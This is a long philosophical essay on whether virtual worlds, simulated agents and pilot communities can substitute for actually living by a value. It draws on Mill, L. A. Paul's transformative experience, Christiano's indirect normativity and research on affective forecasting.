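# Can simulated worlds and pilot communities replace living by a value to find out whether it is good?

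## What is a value experiment, and why would anyone want a substitute for living it?

A value experiment is an attempt to act or live by a value partly to learn whether it is good. For example, a couple might try an open marriage for a year because they think jealousy is a bad guide, a village might abolish private property, or a manager might resolve to tell employees the blunt truth. They have other motives too, but they all expect to learn more about what fidelity, common ownership or candour is worth.

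Experiments of this kind are slow, and their failures harm the people living in them. A method of raising children shows its full results only after twenty years, and a constitution may need several generations. If the method turns out to be bad, the children can't be raised again. So philosophers, computer scientists and founders of new towns have looked for faster or safer ways to learn the same things: virtual worlds that living people enter, computer simulations with artificial inhabitants, and small settlements that their members can leave. How good a substitute any of these could be depends on what people learn by living by a value. The best-known account of that is John Stuart Mill's.

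### Mill's experiments in living

Mill, the English philosopher, argued in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to voice different opinions because nobody is infallible. In the third chapter he extended the argument to conduct. If people can be wrong about what is true, they can also be wrong about how to live, and so "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically" when anyone thinks fit to try them. Custom is evidence of a sort, since it records what earlier people found. But their experience may have been narrow, they may have misinterpreted it, or their conclusions may have been right for people of a different character. And someone who follows a custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in choosing.

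Mill thought that only a few people's experiments would improve on established practices, but that everyone else could then copy the improvements, so experimenters are useful even to neighbours who would never experiment themselves. He did not extend the freedom to experiment to conduct that harms others. Society can bear the inconvenience of conduct that mainly affects the person who engages in it, but someone who breaks a definite obligation to another person is no longer protected from interference.

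The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reads all this as a theory of evidence. In "John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living" (*Ethics*, 1991), she treats Mill's own youth as the test case. His father raised him on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ in value only by amount. At twenty Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about, answered no, and sank into a long depression. Poetry, especially Wordsworth's, helped him recover. On Anderson's reading, Mill's life did not go as Bentham's theory implied a life devoted to it would, and the theory could explain neither his collapse nor his recovery. Mill's later view, which ranks some pleasures above others in kind and gives feeling and imagination a place of their own, explained both better.

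This is evidence from one life, without a control group, and a committed Benthamite has other explanations, such as overwork or a domineering father. Still, Anderson's reading shows what would count as a result. Anyone who holds a conception of the good is committed to some claim about how life will go for people who sincerely follow it, and those people are the ones who can find out that the claim is wrong. A substitute for living by a value would have to be able to produce the same kind of surprise.

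### What acting teaches that thinking does not

*Moral Experiments*, a draft paper by Popper and Hänni (2023), applies Mill's idea to single acts rather than whole lives. In their example, Alice asks a friend how she looks in an unflattering new dress. The friend would normally lie but this time tells the truth, and Alice reacts exactly as expected. She is a little hurt but grateful, and goes to change. The friend has learned no new fact about Alice, but may notice that she doesn't feel she has done anything wrong, and so trust her old rule about kind lies a bit less. Intuitions like this one are the main data in a moral experiment, though Popper and Hänni admit they are messy and perhaps biased. Mill's experiments, by contrast, are mostly about matters of fact, such as whether people of a certain sort are happier in a certain profession.

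Popper and Hänni first argue that acting yields moral information that imagining does not. A person can always stop a thought experiment. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Someone who finds the case unpleasant can stop thinking about it, and nobody dies. She is under little pressure to get the answer right, and she can easily give the answer that makes her look like the person she wants to be. Small studies suggest that people choose differently on paper than when they face such dilemmas in virtual reality or with what they believe are live mice. Some concepts also mix fact and evaluation so thoroughly that only a real case shows whether they apply. An employee who interrupts the boss in a meeting to denounce a bad practice may be much better at judging afterwards whether that was courage or arrogance, even if she foresaw every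 consequence. Popper and Hänni think that this holds on most theories of what morality is. Even someone who denies that there are moral facts can learn from a real case what she cares about.

The evidence here is weaker than the argument. People behave differently when the stakes are real or seem real, but this does not show that they learn more. Popper and Hänni knew of no experiment on whether facing a dilemma changes later choices more than imagining it does. Intuitions may also err in the same direction every time, for instance by favouring victims whom one can see, and we would learn little more from ten experiments that share such a bias than from one.

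Next comes the claim that the information improves later choices. Suppose that someone gives even odds to two theories: that the welfare of animals counts, and that only humans matter. She can flip a coin and be vegan or omnivore for life as it falls. Or she can pay $100 for a class in which she butchers and cooks a chicken, after which (by stipulation) she will know which theory is right and live by it. Both theories give a vegan life a value of 1,000,000. An omnivorous life is worth 0 if animals count and 2,000,000 if they do not. The coin therefore yields 500,000 on average if animals count and 1,500,000 if they do not, while the class yields 999,900 and 1,999,900. At even odds the class is worth 1,499,900 and the coin 1,000,000. (The draft attaches the payoffs to the wrong theories and misprints the total for the class; these figures correct both slips.)

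There is a tempting way to get this sum wrong. One could value the class by each theory over all its possible outcomes, including those in which the student learns that the other theory is true and lives accordingly. By either theory half of the outcomes then count as mistakes, and the coin comes out ahead by exactly the fee. The rule that Popper and Hänni take over from earlier philosophers avoids the error by applying each theory only where it is true:

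v(a) = p₁ · v₁(a, given that theory 1 is true) + … + pₙ · vₙ(a, given that theory n is true)

Here v(a) is the value of the act, p₁ is the probability of the first theory, and v₁ is the act's value by that theory's standard.

Moral experiments are also worth most to people who have most of their choices ahead of them. In a second version of the case, the person has 10,000 days to live, and each day on the right diet instead of a random one is worth 100 on average. If the class takes place on day T, she should pay for it only if it costs less than 100 × (10,000 − T), which is almost a million on the first day and 10,000 when she has a hundred days left.

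Popper and Hänni concede that the formula leaves something out. A person who can list beforehand everything an experiment might teach her could often learn it just by thinking. In real cases, people also discover considerations they hadn't listed, as when someone who had only ever attended to justice discovers that mercy matters. Thought experiments are poor at revealing such considerations because people build them out of concepts they already have, and the same worry applies to any designed artificial world.

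The last claim is that other people benefit. One person learning from an experiment doesn't stop others from learning from it too, and she cannot easily keep the lesson to herself. Economists call this kind of good a public good and expect too little of it to be produced, since the producer bears the burden and others share the benefit. Popper and Hänni conclude that society should bear part of the burden. They want more forgiveness among friends, and lighter punishment for moral mistakes by the young and by pioneers in fields such as gene editing. This is the least persuasive part of the paper. A court would struggle to tell an experiment from an excuse, and Popper and Hänni themselves call the defence unintuitive and admit that the worth of an experiment is hard to assess.

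Substitutes are attractive because a value experiment risks doing wrong. If an act could teach someone that acts of its kind are wrong, there must be a real chance that it is wrong, or there would be nothing to find out. Popper and Hänni call an act a "local" wrong if it would be wrong apart from what it teaches. If the adviser were going to drop dead as soon as she had dealt with the dress, and nobody else would ever hear of it, the lesson would be worthless and she clearly should not experiment on Alice. If she has a life ahead of her, what she learns may outweigh the hurt to Alice.

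Many people will object to that trade, because Alice is hurt while other friends benefit. Popper and Hänni reply that a person can instead put herself in unfamiliar positions, such as running a local club, where she can learn moral lessons without deliberately wronging anyone. This only partly solves the problem, because the club's members, who did not join to educate her, still suffer from her mistakes as a novice.

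Popper and Hänni briefly consider whether the experimenter could practise on a simulated Alice. They find it plausible that a perfect computer simulation could replace a real experiment. But a simulation good enough to provide the moral information might contain a conscious agent, to whom the experimenter would owe much the same as to anyone else. The experiment would then wrong that agent instead of Alice.

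### The long reflection

If early moral information is worth a great deal to someone with 10,000 days left, it should be worth far more to a species that may last for billions of years. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed something similar for humanity. In Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and comparable catastrophes. It then enters the long reflection, a period in which it works out what is valuable before setting out to realise its potential. In a podcast interview quoted in Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating such questions for 10,000 years, with existential risk close to zero and no move to the stars in the meantime. He said that "a mere 10,000 is actually absolutely nothing" compared with billions of years.

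If Mill is right that people learn what values are worth partly by living them, ten billion people who debate while keeping everything else fixed will miss much of the evidence. But if they try new ways of life on a large scale, the trial may change them permanently. A society that doubles the human lifespan or redesigns the human brain cannot easily go back, and the people judging the result will be the ones the change produced.

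Stocker has several objections to the proposal. First, he doubts that humanity could begin the reflection without already having made the kind of momentous decision that the reflection is meant to examine. Ending the danger of nuclear war, for example, might take a world government or a single power with a monopoly of the weapons. Giving participants the enhanced intelligence that MacAskill hopes they will have would be another such decision. The best reply is that some decisions are harder to reverse than others. Ord requires only that humanity keep its most important options open, and an arms treaty rules out much less than redesigning the species does. This reply narrows Stocker's objection but doesn't answer it in the case of a permanent world government.

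He also asks why 500 generations should give up their own gains for descendants more remote from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. Ord's answer in *The Precipice* is that most people alive at the time might take only a passing interest in the reflection, while the pursuit of knowledge, prosperity and justice went on around it. If so, those generations would mostly have to postpone irreversible projects, which is a much easier sacrifice to ask for.

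But the postponement is unstable. If the first group to settle the galaxy gains an enormous prize, each group has a reason to break the truce, and the more likely a breach looks, the less anyone gains by waiting. Stocker infers that only authoritarian institutions could enforce the postponement. He also gives the best counter-argument, which is that the reflection may not need to be long. By the estimates he cites, all human minds in history have performed about 10³⁶ computations, while a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. Such a machine could finish the reflection in days, before a race had time to develop. Stocker replies that somebody must first build the machine, and that humanity could make its fatal mistake in the meantime. That seems right, but it moves the difficulty to a shorter and perhaps more manageable period.

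Stocker also doubts that the reflection would find anything, because philosophers are shaped by the societies they live in. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and the thinkers of the long reflection might be just as blind to whatever their own society depended on. Stocker suggests this could be the creation and destruction of trillions of artificial minds along the way. He adds that Thucydides owed his strengths as well as his weaknesses to his own time and place. The natural reply is Mill's, which is to have the thinkers live in many different societies so that some can see what others miss. This reply accepts that societies shape their thinkers, and it changes the proposal from a debate into a set of trials.

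Finally, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Stocker suspects that there is no single best way of life to discover. Athens and Sparta each achieved goods that the other had to give up. But finding that several incompatible ways of life are all worth having would still be an important discovery, and people could act on it by making room for each. Ord asks only that humanity be confident enough about the broad shape of its aims before each irreversible step, not that it have a complete answer.

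### Three ways round the difficulty

The reflection therefore needs trials that leave the rest of the world unchanged. Writers have proposed getting them from virtual worlds, simulated participants and pilot communities. In a virtual world, a living person puts on a headset or logs on to a shared online space and lives for a while under rules that do not hold outside. Simulated participants are person-like processes inside a computer. They might be language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to play a person with a memory, goals and a daily routine, or one day they might be whole brain emulations, hypothetical models of particular brains detailed enough to behave as those brains would. A pilot community is a bounded settlement of living people whose rules differ from those of the society around it.

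| Substitute | Who lives the trial | How long it lasts | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual world | Living people, who go home afterwards | As long as a participant will stay in: minutes or hours at a stretch, with repeat visits possible | Events in the world, but not what participants remember or how it changed them |
| Simulated participants | Programs, while living people watch | Whatever the operator chooses; fast hardware could pack years into hours | The whole run, by a restart; if the participants can suffer, their suffering still took place |
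| Pilot community | Living members, including any children born there | Years to generations | The rules and the membership, but not the years, the savings or an upbringing |

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) makes the boldest use of a simulated participant. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to state precisely what goal a very capable AI system should pursue, without writing out human values by hand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general strategy indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* page defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano's version goes roughly like this.

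1. Collect measurements of one person's brain and define, mathematically, a model that accounts for them.
2. Define an imaginary environment in which that modelled person has unlimited computing power and as much time as she wants.
3. Let her think. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his announcement of the idea on the forum LessWrong, Christiano expected that she would soon make herself an extremely pleasant place to work. She would also make herself a community, out of copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.
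4. Take her final output, which is a single number, and give the AI the goal of making that number as high as it can. She decides how the number depends on what the AI does, and so she can steer it.

Nobody has to run this process, because the AI only needs to reason about what it would produce. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post, compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below some gigantic bound, a definition that is exact even though no one can do the counting. If the process worked, it would be a long reflection that takes no time in the outside world. The person inside could run whole societies as trials. Christiano did not think this was an adequate solution to controlling AI, but he claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

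Readers on LessWrong soon pointed out ways it could go wrong. Someone shut in a box for a century with one moral question might grow resentful or go mad, and answer out of spite. Christiano replied that his subject would have unlimited resources and company, which addresses loneliness but creates other problems. A person with total control over her surroundings could become absorbed in pleasure and put the question off forever. Small early choices about the environment could lead to large differences in the answer. She would also have to keep her own values steady while organising a society of copies, which one commenter thought far too hard for a single person. Christiano added that she would soon realise she was in a hypothetical situation, and might then change her mind about how much people in such situations matter.

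Another LessWrong post, *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, objects that the scheme leaves all the hard work to simulated humans instead of explaining how to idealise a person's values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises the objection most relevant to value experiments by asking whether the modelled person should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, so perhaps she shouldn't. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of what grounds human sympathy, so perhaps she should. Whoever builds the model has to decide, and so takes an ethical position before the deliberation begins. Designers of virtual worlds and simulated towns face the same choice about fidelity, meaning which features of real life a trial must reproduce for its lesson to hold.

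Lukas Gloor generalises the problem in his Effective Altruism Forum series on moral uncertainty and anti-realism. He uses "moral reflection environment" for any setting, for one person or a whole society, in which people stop and think about their values for a long time. In *The Moral Uncertainty Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* he argues that every such setting changes how people reflect, so someone has to judge which changes are acceptable. Some are pitfalls that a careful designer could avoid, at least in theory, while others are neither good nor bad in themselves. One example he thinks people overlook is the absence of urgent causes. Many people became dedicated altruists out of a kind of desperation about the state of the world. In a reflection environment somebody has already dealt with the emergencies, so people who form their values there may never develop that sort of commitment. It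 is hard to say which group would see more clearly, but the example does show that the safety that makes a protected trial attractive also influences its verdict.

MacAskill moved some way towards living trials in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He still envisages a stable period free from catastrophe, but he wants the world in that period to be morally exploratory, with many cultures and political systems side by side, open argument, and fairly free migration between societies. If people leave one society for another, that is some evidence that the second is better for those who moved. He does not accept faster growth or higher birth rates as evidence of moral superiority. He likes the idea of using charter cities, which have their own laws within a larger state, as laboratories. His example is Shenzhen, which China gave more liberal economic rules than the rest of the country from around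 1980. Advocates of charter cities usually have free markets in mind. There could equally be Marxist, environmentalist or anarchist charter cities, as MacAskill points out, but few of those actually planned are so adventurous.

The scheme needs some fixed rules. No culture may grow strong enough to conquer the rest, people must be able to leave, and those in power may not lie or brainwash. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because the world must lock in some institutions to stop any one set of values from taking over permanently. Those institutions are not neutral between the ways of life being tested. A settlement that every member knows she can leave would be an odd test of a community whose central value is a lifelong vow, as in some monastic orders.

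## Can you know what a way of life is like without living it?

People who build virtual worlds, simulations or pilot communities hope to show what a life is like before anyone has to commit to it. The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this is impossible for some lives. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a child, but joining the army or emigrating can also be transformative. If she is right, someone deciding whether to take up such a life can get the knowledge the decision seems to need only by living it.

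### Paul's argument

In her best-known thought experiment, someone has a single chance to become a vampire. The offer is very attractive in Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), where modern vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and all of the person's friends and relatives have already converted and love it. Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) adds a friend who explains that you have to become a vampire to understand the value of being one. The person can question vampires for years and still not know what being a vampire is like.

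Paul thinks parenthood has the same structure for someone who has never had a child. She makes roughly the following argument in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) and in the book.

1. People ordinarily make a big personal choice by imagining what each life would be like for them and choosing the one that seems better.
2. To judge in this way how good a life would be, a person has to know what living it is like.
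3. Some experiences are so new in kind that a person can learn what they are like only by having them.
4. For someone who has never had a child, raising her own child is such an experience.
5. So she cannot rationally decide whether to have a child in the ordinary way.

The conclusion applies equally to refusing. A woman who stays childless because she imagined motherhood and disliked it has relied on an experience she had no way to imagine accurately. But *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017) points out that such choices fail to be rational only if one assumes what Paul regards as our culture's model of rational choice. Sometimes a person can also decide without imagining the experience. If she knows that a baby would leave the relatives she looks after without enough to eat, that is reason enough not to have one.

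These five steps concern only what the life is like. Paul argues separately that becoming a parent changes some of a person's deepest preferences, so even someone with a perfect preview would have to decide whether to go by what she cares about now or by what she would care about afterwards. An experience can teach people something new without changing who they are, as tasting a new food does. In the cases that interest Paul, though, the new knowledge causes the change. A parent's priorities shift because she finds out what it is like to love her particular child.

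### Mary, Vegemite and the artificial experience

The third step comes from the philosophy of mind. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry, Jackson thought it obvious that Mary would learn something when she first saw colour, and he concluded that not all facts are physical.

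The American philosopher David Lewis accepted the observation but rejected the conclusion. His example in the *Postscript to “Mad Pain and Martian Pain”* (1983) is Vegemite, a yeast spread. No lecture can teach someone who has never tasted it what it tastes like. Lewis argues that she lacks an ability rather than a fact. People who have tasted it can recognise it again, imagine it, and predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. He compares them to a machine that stores information and also makes a template of every pattern someone shows it. Even a full description of a new pattern doesn't give the machine a template. Lewis developed the idea in *What Experience Teaches* (1988).

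Paul's argument works whether Mary gains a fact or an ability. Either way, she lacked it in the room, and a prospective parent wants this same ability to imagine her future and predict her reactions.

In stating the argument he is about to answer, Lewis also allows that someone could learn the taste of Vegemite without eating any if the experience, or "counterfeit traces of it", were produced in her artificially. On this view, she learns from having the experience, whatever causes it. A childless man would therefore learn what raising his own child is like from a machine that gave him that experience, but not from a documentary.

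Even a vivid artificial experience could leave someone ignorant of what she wanted to know. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, Marianna leaves the black-and-white surroundings she has always lived in for a place with abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, but no view of the sky. She has now seen blue, but she can't tell which of her new colours other people see when they look up on a clear day. Similarly, someone who tried communal living in a simulation might feel intense loyalty to the group without knowing whether members of real communes feel anything like it.

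### Can people work it out from what they already know?

Several critics deny the fourth step. Elizabeth Harman offers herself as a counterexample in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015). She has a sister seven years younger, toward whom she sometimes felt like a parent. She had also watched a close friend with a new baby, and had loved that baby. Having her own child was not a revelation. She felt a new kind of joy, but she had known that she would. Harman grants that a woman can't know beforehand whether she will have an easy pregnancy or a baby who sleeps. But she argues that a woman may still know what each possibility would be like, and that ordinary decision-making can cope with not knowing which will happen.

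Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* that what an experience is like depends on its outward features and on what the person having it is like, and that she can know about both. For example, new parents are short of money and sleep, and philosophy graduate students already know how that feels.

Meena Krishnamurthy divides parenthood into experiences that most people have already had with somebody else, such as caring for someone or being angry with them. *More on phenomenal knowledge and rationality*, a pair of blog posts, also argues that people can learn about a new experience from similar ones, using the example of a Mary who grew up in a pink room. Pink is enough like red for her to have some idea whether she would enjoy red. Loving one's own child may be unlike loving anyone else's, but a rational choice needs only an estimate of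 how good the experience would be. If people had to know exactly what an experience was like before choosing it, nobody could rationally order chocolate ice cream, because they would never have eaten it on that day and in that mood.

This is a good answer to the claim that rational choice is impossible. It helps less when someone wants to know whether a particular way of life is good, because a person who has only seen pink can't tell how far off her estimate of red might be.

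According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry, Paul replies that Harman may have known what parenthood would be like, but if so, a sufficiently similar experience earlier in her life had already transformed her. What is transformative for one person need not be for another. This reply preserves the definition but weakens the claim about parenthood, since it leaves open how many prospective parents are like Harman. Paul and a colleague, Xie, are studying this by surveying expectant parents before and after the birth, according to the John Templeton Foundation. The survey is meant to show whether parents feel they have learned something profound that only the experience could teach, though they could feel this and be wrong.

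Paul's reply creates a problem for simulations. If a simulated family life were close enough to the real thing to teach a childless person what parenthood is like, entering the simulation would itself be the transformative experience. She could not know beforehand what it would be like, so deciding whether to enter would raise the same problem as deciding whether to have a child. Her priorities might also change while she was inside. To learn what parenthood is like, she would have to come to love the simulated child, but she would then judge parenthood as a parent who had just lost a child.

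The simulation would still have advantages, since no real child would depend on her and she could go back to her job on Monday. But Paul points out that people can sometimes undo an action without undoing what the experience did to them, and a simulation would make only the action easier to undo. A simulation would be a safer guide to things people can learn without changing much themselves, such as how noisy a shared house is.

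### Imagination and testimony

Other critics agree that people often fail to foresee such experiences, but blame poor imagination. Amy Kind (2020) thinks that imagining parenthood differs from imagining a first evening of babysitting only in being harder, and that someone with a good enough imagination could start from the evening and scale up. Nomy Arpaly (2020) calls people's imaginations "crappy". She argues that people overlook details. Few, for example, have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. She adds that people are overconfident, so they dismiss testimony that would correct them, as when a family refuses to believe a depressed relative's account of her depression.

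Paul is much more sceptical about imagination. In her *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she challenges you to tell a veteran that you know what it was like to fight in Vietnam because you have seen a graphic film about the war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that her critics' case is weakest for someone who gains or loses a sense, since a person blind from birth has no similar experience to scale up. Many ways of life are more familiar than that. Someone considering a village with common ownership already knows what sharing, resentment and committee meetings are like. If she is likely to misjudge village life by overlooking details, even a crude trial could help her notice them.

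She could also ask people who already live there whether it is good. Harman imagines a box that many people have opened. They all report an amazing experience, unlike anything they had anticipated, and seem to lead more fulfilling lives afterwards. Opening the box would be rational even without knowing what the experience is like.

Sarah Moss (2018) explains when this kind of evidence falls short. Suppose that half of the people who have given birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who declined an epidural, an injection for pain relief, say the same. A pregnant woman who is going to decline one, or hasn't decided, doesn't know that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is 50%. With parenthood or life in a commune, we may not know which traits separate the people who flourish from those who don't. In that case, a newcomer can't rule out that she belongs to a group whose experience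 is unlike most people's, however many members she talks to.

Psychologists have tested how well people predict their own feelings and whether others' reports do better, but even accurate reports would not satisfy Paul. Someone can tell a man who has been blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour once he can see, and he still won't know what seeing green is like. He may want to know, because if he gained sight he would lose some of the skill he now uses to find his way around. Paul suggests that people choose a transformative life to discover what it is like and who they will become. People can also refuse it because they want to stay as they are.

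Choosing a life for the sake of discovery, as Paul's chooser does, is close to running a value experiment. But she makes her discovery however the life turns out, while an experimenter also wants to know whether it turned out well.

### Weighing the present self against the later one

It is difficult to judge a way of life after living it, because the person judging may have changed. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that he may then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that, if he does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. It would be strange to reassure him by saying that the later man will be very contented.

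Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a rule for such cases. A person's present and future selves may each value an option differently. She gives each self a weight, multiplies the option's value to each self by that self's weight, and adds up the results:

V(option) = w₁ · (value to the present self) + w₂ · (value to the later self)

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to join a religious community. Staying out is worth 5 to her both now and later. Joining is worth 2 to her now, but if she joins she will come to value the life at 9. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.7 and her later self 0.3, joining scores 1.4 + 2.7 = 4.1, and she should stay out. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it scores 0.8 + 5.4 = 6.2, and she should join. The two options tie when her present self has a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57. Parfit's Russian in effect gives his later self a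 weight of zero.

Pettigrew also allows for uncertainty about how people will change. Suppose that half of those who join come to value the life at 9, while the other half never come to like it and value it at 1. The later value is then 5 on average, and even with the second pair of weights, joining scores only 0.8 + 3 = 3.8.

A trial could make some of these numbers more accurate. A pilot community that had run for twenty years could show how often people come to love the life, and perhaps how much. But the woman could not learn from it how far she should defer to the person she would become. She could not find out by joining either, because she would then be choosing the weights as a convert.

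The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections that Paul raised in 2022. The first is that the rule treats a person's future selves as other people whose interests she has to balance, when the difficulty is that she is supposed to become one of them. The second is that the rule needs the different selves' ratings to be on a common scale. If the convert is simply more effusive, so that her 9 equals 4.5 in the present self's units, joining scores 0.8 + 2.7 = 3.5 with the second pair of weights, and staying out again scores higher. Pettigrew has a method for matching the scales, but whether any such comparison succeeds is an open question.

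### The converted judge

Suppose almost everyone who joins the community says she is glad she did. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed that such testimony could settle which of two pleasures is better. On his view, the more desirable pleasure is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer, and not because they feel morally obliged to. This test fits well with his idea of experiments in living, since anyone who wants to compare a commune with a private household should ask people who know both.

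But the vampires seem to pass the test, since all of them were once human. Paul compares them to people who have had a frontal lobotomy and seem very content afterwards. Nobody takes their contentment as a reason to have the operation, because the operation produced it.

Mill considered a similar problem, that many people love the higher pleasures when young and later sink into idleness. He answered that they had first lost the capacity for those pleasures, so they were no longer competent to compare. The same rule disqualifies the lobotomy patients, but it is easy to abuse. A monk can use it to dismiss worldly people for having lost the capacity for contemplation, and they can dismiss him for having lost the capacity for family life. The test works best with judges who can still enjoy both lives, and a life that changes people thoroughly will leave few of them.

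A judge can also go wrong with all her capacities intact. Harman imagines a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. She correctly predicts that she will love the child and be glad she had it. This is a bad reason to have one now, because loving a child makes it reasonable to be glad that the child exists, even if the mother's life would have gone better otherwise. By contrast, a student who studies tonight because she will be glad tomorrow is reasoning well, since she will be glad about passing the exam, which she already cares about.

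Harman concludes that people should ask converts for their reasons. Suppose a commune member says she would never have met her husband if she had not joined. That may be an excellent reason for her to be glad, but it is almost no evidence of whether common property is good. If she can say what she gained, what she gave up and how her life would probably have gone otherwise, her verdict is much stronger evidence.

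Adaptive preferences, which people have adjusted to what they can get, are another reason for caution. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen attributed this to the widows having learned not to complain, rather than to better health.

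People can too easily dismiss an inconvenient endorsement in this way. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and others put this down to adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected that this diagnosis assumes disability is bad for people, which is the question at issue. An outsider who discounts the happiness of a commune's members on the grounds that communes are oppressive makes the same mistake, and no experiment could change his mind.

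In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster offers a test that doesn't require knowing beforehand which life is better. Someone who moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city may have learned something about it, or may just have got used to it. If she has learned something, she should still prefer the city after returning to the village, whereas a preference that came only from getting used to the city should change back. The test requires being able to return, which members of a pilot community may be able to do but someone who has become a vampire can't. It isn't conclusive, because a preference produced by very effective indoctrination would also last after the return.

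In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people more often become someone new by working towards a value over months or years than by making one big choice. A student signs up for a music appreciation class because she suspects there is something in classical music she can't yet hear. She knows that her present reasons for listening are inadequate, and she expects to have better ones later. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic". Along the way the student can notice that she hears more than she did last month, or that after a year she is still bored.

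This gradual change makes the person who judges the new values less of a stranger to her earlier self. The student worked to become someone who loves the symphony, and she made many judgments along the way. But people also drift into cults in small steps, and each step can seem to confirm the one before. So gradual change doesn't show that the new values are good, although it gives people more chances to ask for reasons, or to go home for a while and see whether their preferences last.

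Callard's example also suggests a difficulty for anyone who enters a way of life only to test it. The student learns to hear the music partly because she trusts that there is something to hear and works at it. A visitor who spends a month in a monastery but holds back to stay impartial may honestly report that she found nothing of value. The monks could reasonably reply that she never tried their way of life.

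## Can other people's reports stand in for your own experience?

Someone who can't foresee what a life would be like can still ask the people who live it. Psychologists can test whether these answers would serve her better than her own guess. They use the term "affective forecasting" for predicting one's own feelings about a future event or condition, and "surrogation" for basing that prediction on the report of someone who has already had the experience. Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard, has studied both, and he thinks most people trust their own forecasts too much and strangers' reports too little.

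### How people mispredict their feelings

In American universities, a young professor's career can depend on getting tenure, a permanent post. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after getting tenure, and after failing to get it. Another 67 people, who had gone through the tenure decision in the previous ten years, reported how happy they were. The scale ran from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

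| Time since the decision | Outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | Tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| 1–5 years | No tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6–10 years | Tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| 6–10 years | No tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The professors expected that failing to get tenure would lower their scores by about two and a half points in the first five years. The actual gap between those who got tenure and those who didn't was about half a point, which could have been chance. The professors correctly predicted that they would recover eventually, but they expected it to take longer than it did. However, only seven respondents had failed to get tenure in the past five years, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Those who dreaded failure most may also have worked hardest to avoid it, so the people who failed may never have cared much about tenure.

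To get round that problem, Gilbert and colleagues questioned the same people before and after an event they couldn't control. They stopped 57 voters at a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the defeated candidate had predicted that their happiness would be 4.07, but they reported 5.33. Their opinion of the winner, George W. Bush, had also improved, though he had not yet taken office.

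In a third study, students who had never been through a break-up predicted that their happiness two months after one would be 3.89, but students with a recent break-up reported 5.42. Single students predicted quite accurately, however, how happy people in relationships were. Across all three studies, the overestimate had an average effect size (r) of about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones.

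Gilbert and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call the psychological immune system, the habits of rationalising and excusing that help people make the best of bad news. These habits work best unnoticed, so people forget to allow for them. In a laboratory test, students imagined or received an unflattering verdict on their personality from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. A program's verdict is easier to dismiss, but the students predicting their reactions didn't allow for this.

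This is encouraging for someone afraid of trying a new way of life, because a failure would probably hurt her for less time than she expects. But it also makes reports of contentment harder to interpret. If voters can quickly grow fond of a governor they are stuck with, members may also grow fond of a commune they can't afford to leave.

People also give too much weight to whichever difference they are thinking about. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life, from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. After adjustment for differences such as ethnicity, students' ratings of their own satisfaction differed by 0.01 points between the regions.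 Yet Midwesterners expected Californians to be 0.57 points more satisfied, and Californians expected a 0.64-point advantage for themselves, in each case about 0.3 of a standard deviation. Californians were four points happier with their winters, but this had little effect on their overall satisfaction with life.

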